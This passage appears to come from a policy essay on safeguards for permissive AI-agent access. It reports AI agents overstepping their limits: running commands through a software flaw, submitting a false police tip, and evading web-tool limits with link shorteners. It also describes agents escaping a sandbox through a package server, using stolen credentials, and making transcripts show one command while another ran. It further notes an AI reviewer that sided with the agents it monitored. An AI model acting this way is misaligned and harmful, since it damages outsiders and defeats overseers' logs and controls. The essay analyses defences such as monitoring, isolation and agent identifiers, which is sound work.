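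The next report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), describes less severe behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the practical effects minimal.

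The best-known case involved no hacking. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that one page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and that the model filled in the form and sent a false tip. Anthropic did not tell the police where the tip came from until 7 October, almost twelve weeks later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

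Anthropic responded by cutting off web access in all its internal tests (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). It has also built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*).

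No customer check could have prevented these incidents either, because Anthropic was running the agents itself. Checks would probably not prevent similar incidents when an outside user has excellent credentials. For example, the UK AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned behaviour by Claude Mythos 5 during the institute's own cyber tests.

### What a permissive tier needs besides vetting

In August, OpenAI acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from "misuse or misalignment". It required Daybreak customers to take some measures against these risks and only recommended others.

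| Measure | Status | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Required | The customer |
| Approved uses and a signed legal attestation | Required | The customer |
| Account security, with hardware keys for individuals from 1 September | Required | The account |
| Monitoring by OpenAI | Condition of access | Use of the account |
| Auto-review of risky actions instead of full access | Strongly encouraged | The agent's actions |
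| Isolation from sensitive live systems and the open internet | Advised | The agent's environment |
| A defined scope, enforced by permission settings | Advised | The agent's permissions |
| Extra monitoring and human oversight for riskier work | Advised | The agent's actions |

Apart from OpenAI's own monitoring, every requirement concerns the customer or the account. The measures that would restrain an agent left running overnight are optional. OpenAI has some reason for this, since penetration testers often have to work on live systems, which a strict isolation rule would prevent. But it could make the restraints the default and ask customers to justify each exception. Anthropic goes further in one respect by requiring Red Team organizations to limit outgoing network traffic.

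OpenAI had tested the sandbox that its agents escaped from. The agents could not reach the internet directly, but the package server could, and they exploited it to send requests for them. A customer who isolates an agent therefore has to check what every service available to the agent can do.

The hospital's tester should give the agent a login that works only on the records server and block connections to all other addresses. If the agent then misreads its scope, the mistake matters little because it couldn't reach the billing company's server.

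OpenAI's auto-review examines actions that need extra permissions before they run and can block destructive ones, so the tester doesn't have to approve thousands of harmless commands. When OpenAI applied it to records of the July incident, it flagged many of the dangerous actions. But an AI reviewer can be too lenient. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, it played down a malicious change to Hugging Face's code partly because other agents had approved the change. A person should therefore decide on the few actions that could do serious damage.

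The agents in July developed a way to make a transcript show one command while another ran, and METR found signs of this in at least 96 transcripts. The examples were small experiments, but they show why logs should be kept on a machine the agent cannot alter. This matters most for customers with zero data retention, because the provider has no copy to compare with theirs.

A responsible human has to receive the alerts and have the authority to stop the run. OpenAI staff saw the early signs in May, but the warning did not reach the people who could act on it. For the hospital's test, both the tester and someone at the hospital need to be reachable all night. Even a 30-minute response may be too slow for agents this fast, so OpenAI is aiming for automatic shutdown in severe cases.

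### Agent identifiers

When an agent on the tester's laptop probes a server, the server's owner sees little more than an internet address. Some researchers have proposed giving agents identifiers, similar to number plates on cars. The provider would issue an identifier at the start of a run and record the customer, model and permissions linked to it. Software would attach the identifier to each outgoing request, along with a digital signature that a website could check.

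The website could send the identifier to the provider with a complaint, without learning the customer's name, and the provider could stop the run and contact the customer. If the agent started subagents, their identifiers would lead back to the same customer. Model providers would then hear from victims, as cloud providers already do. In the Philadelphia case, the police site could have filtered out the tip or traced it within a day if it had checked for identifiers.

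An identifier can help people find out who is responsible for an action afterwards, but it does not prevent the action, and it helps only if the agent's requests carry the right one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face sent much of their traffic through a third party's cloud sandbox that they had taken over, and they used other people's credentials. Their requests would have carried no identifier, or one that pointed to the wrong customer. A criminal can also remove the identifier, or use an open-weight model that never had one. Websites could refuse agents without identifiers, but an agent that operates an ordinary browser is hard to tell from a person.

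Identifiers also create a privacy risk. If an agent kept the same one for months, websites could compare records and track its owner's activity across their sites, so a new identifier for each run would be safer.

### When autonomy should decide the tier

Providers mainly use cyber skill to decide which models to restrict. That would not have prevented the false police tip, because any model that can fill in a form could have sent it. The tip went out because the model could act on a stranger's website with nobody checking first. Toh and Jain's proposal to rate autonomy separately from capability fits this case well.

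If an agent can act without a person's approval in ways that affect outsiders and are hard to undo, the access tier should be based on its autonomy. Long runs and large numbers of agents add to the risk. According to OpenAI, the July attack came mainly from agents with very large reasoning budgets, and some of them ran for days.

| Agent | What should decide the tier |
|---|---|
| Writes exploits in a sealed container | Cyber skill |
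| Fixes bugs for hours in the customer's own test copy | Neither; ordinary access is enough |
| Fills in forms and sends messages on other people's websites | Autonomy |
| Tests a live hospital network overnight | Whichever gives the stricter tier |

The second row matters because long unattended runs are normal for coding agents, so a rule based only on running time would put a large share of ordinary programmers through checks meant for penetration testers.

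In a stricter tier for autonomy, the provider should ask how the customer limits the agent, rather than for proof of identity, and should test those limits where it can. Checking a passport would not have changed what Claude Haiku 4.5 typed into the police form. An instruction to the model is not enough, since in another case that Anderson reports, Claude submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped just before submitting them. A web tool that cannot submit a form until a person approves it would have prevented both mistakes.
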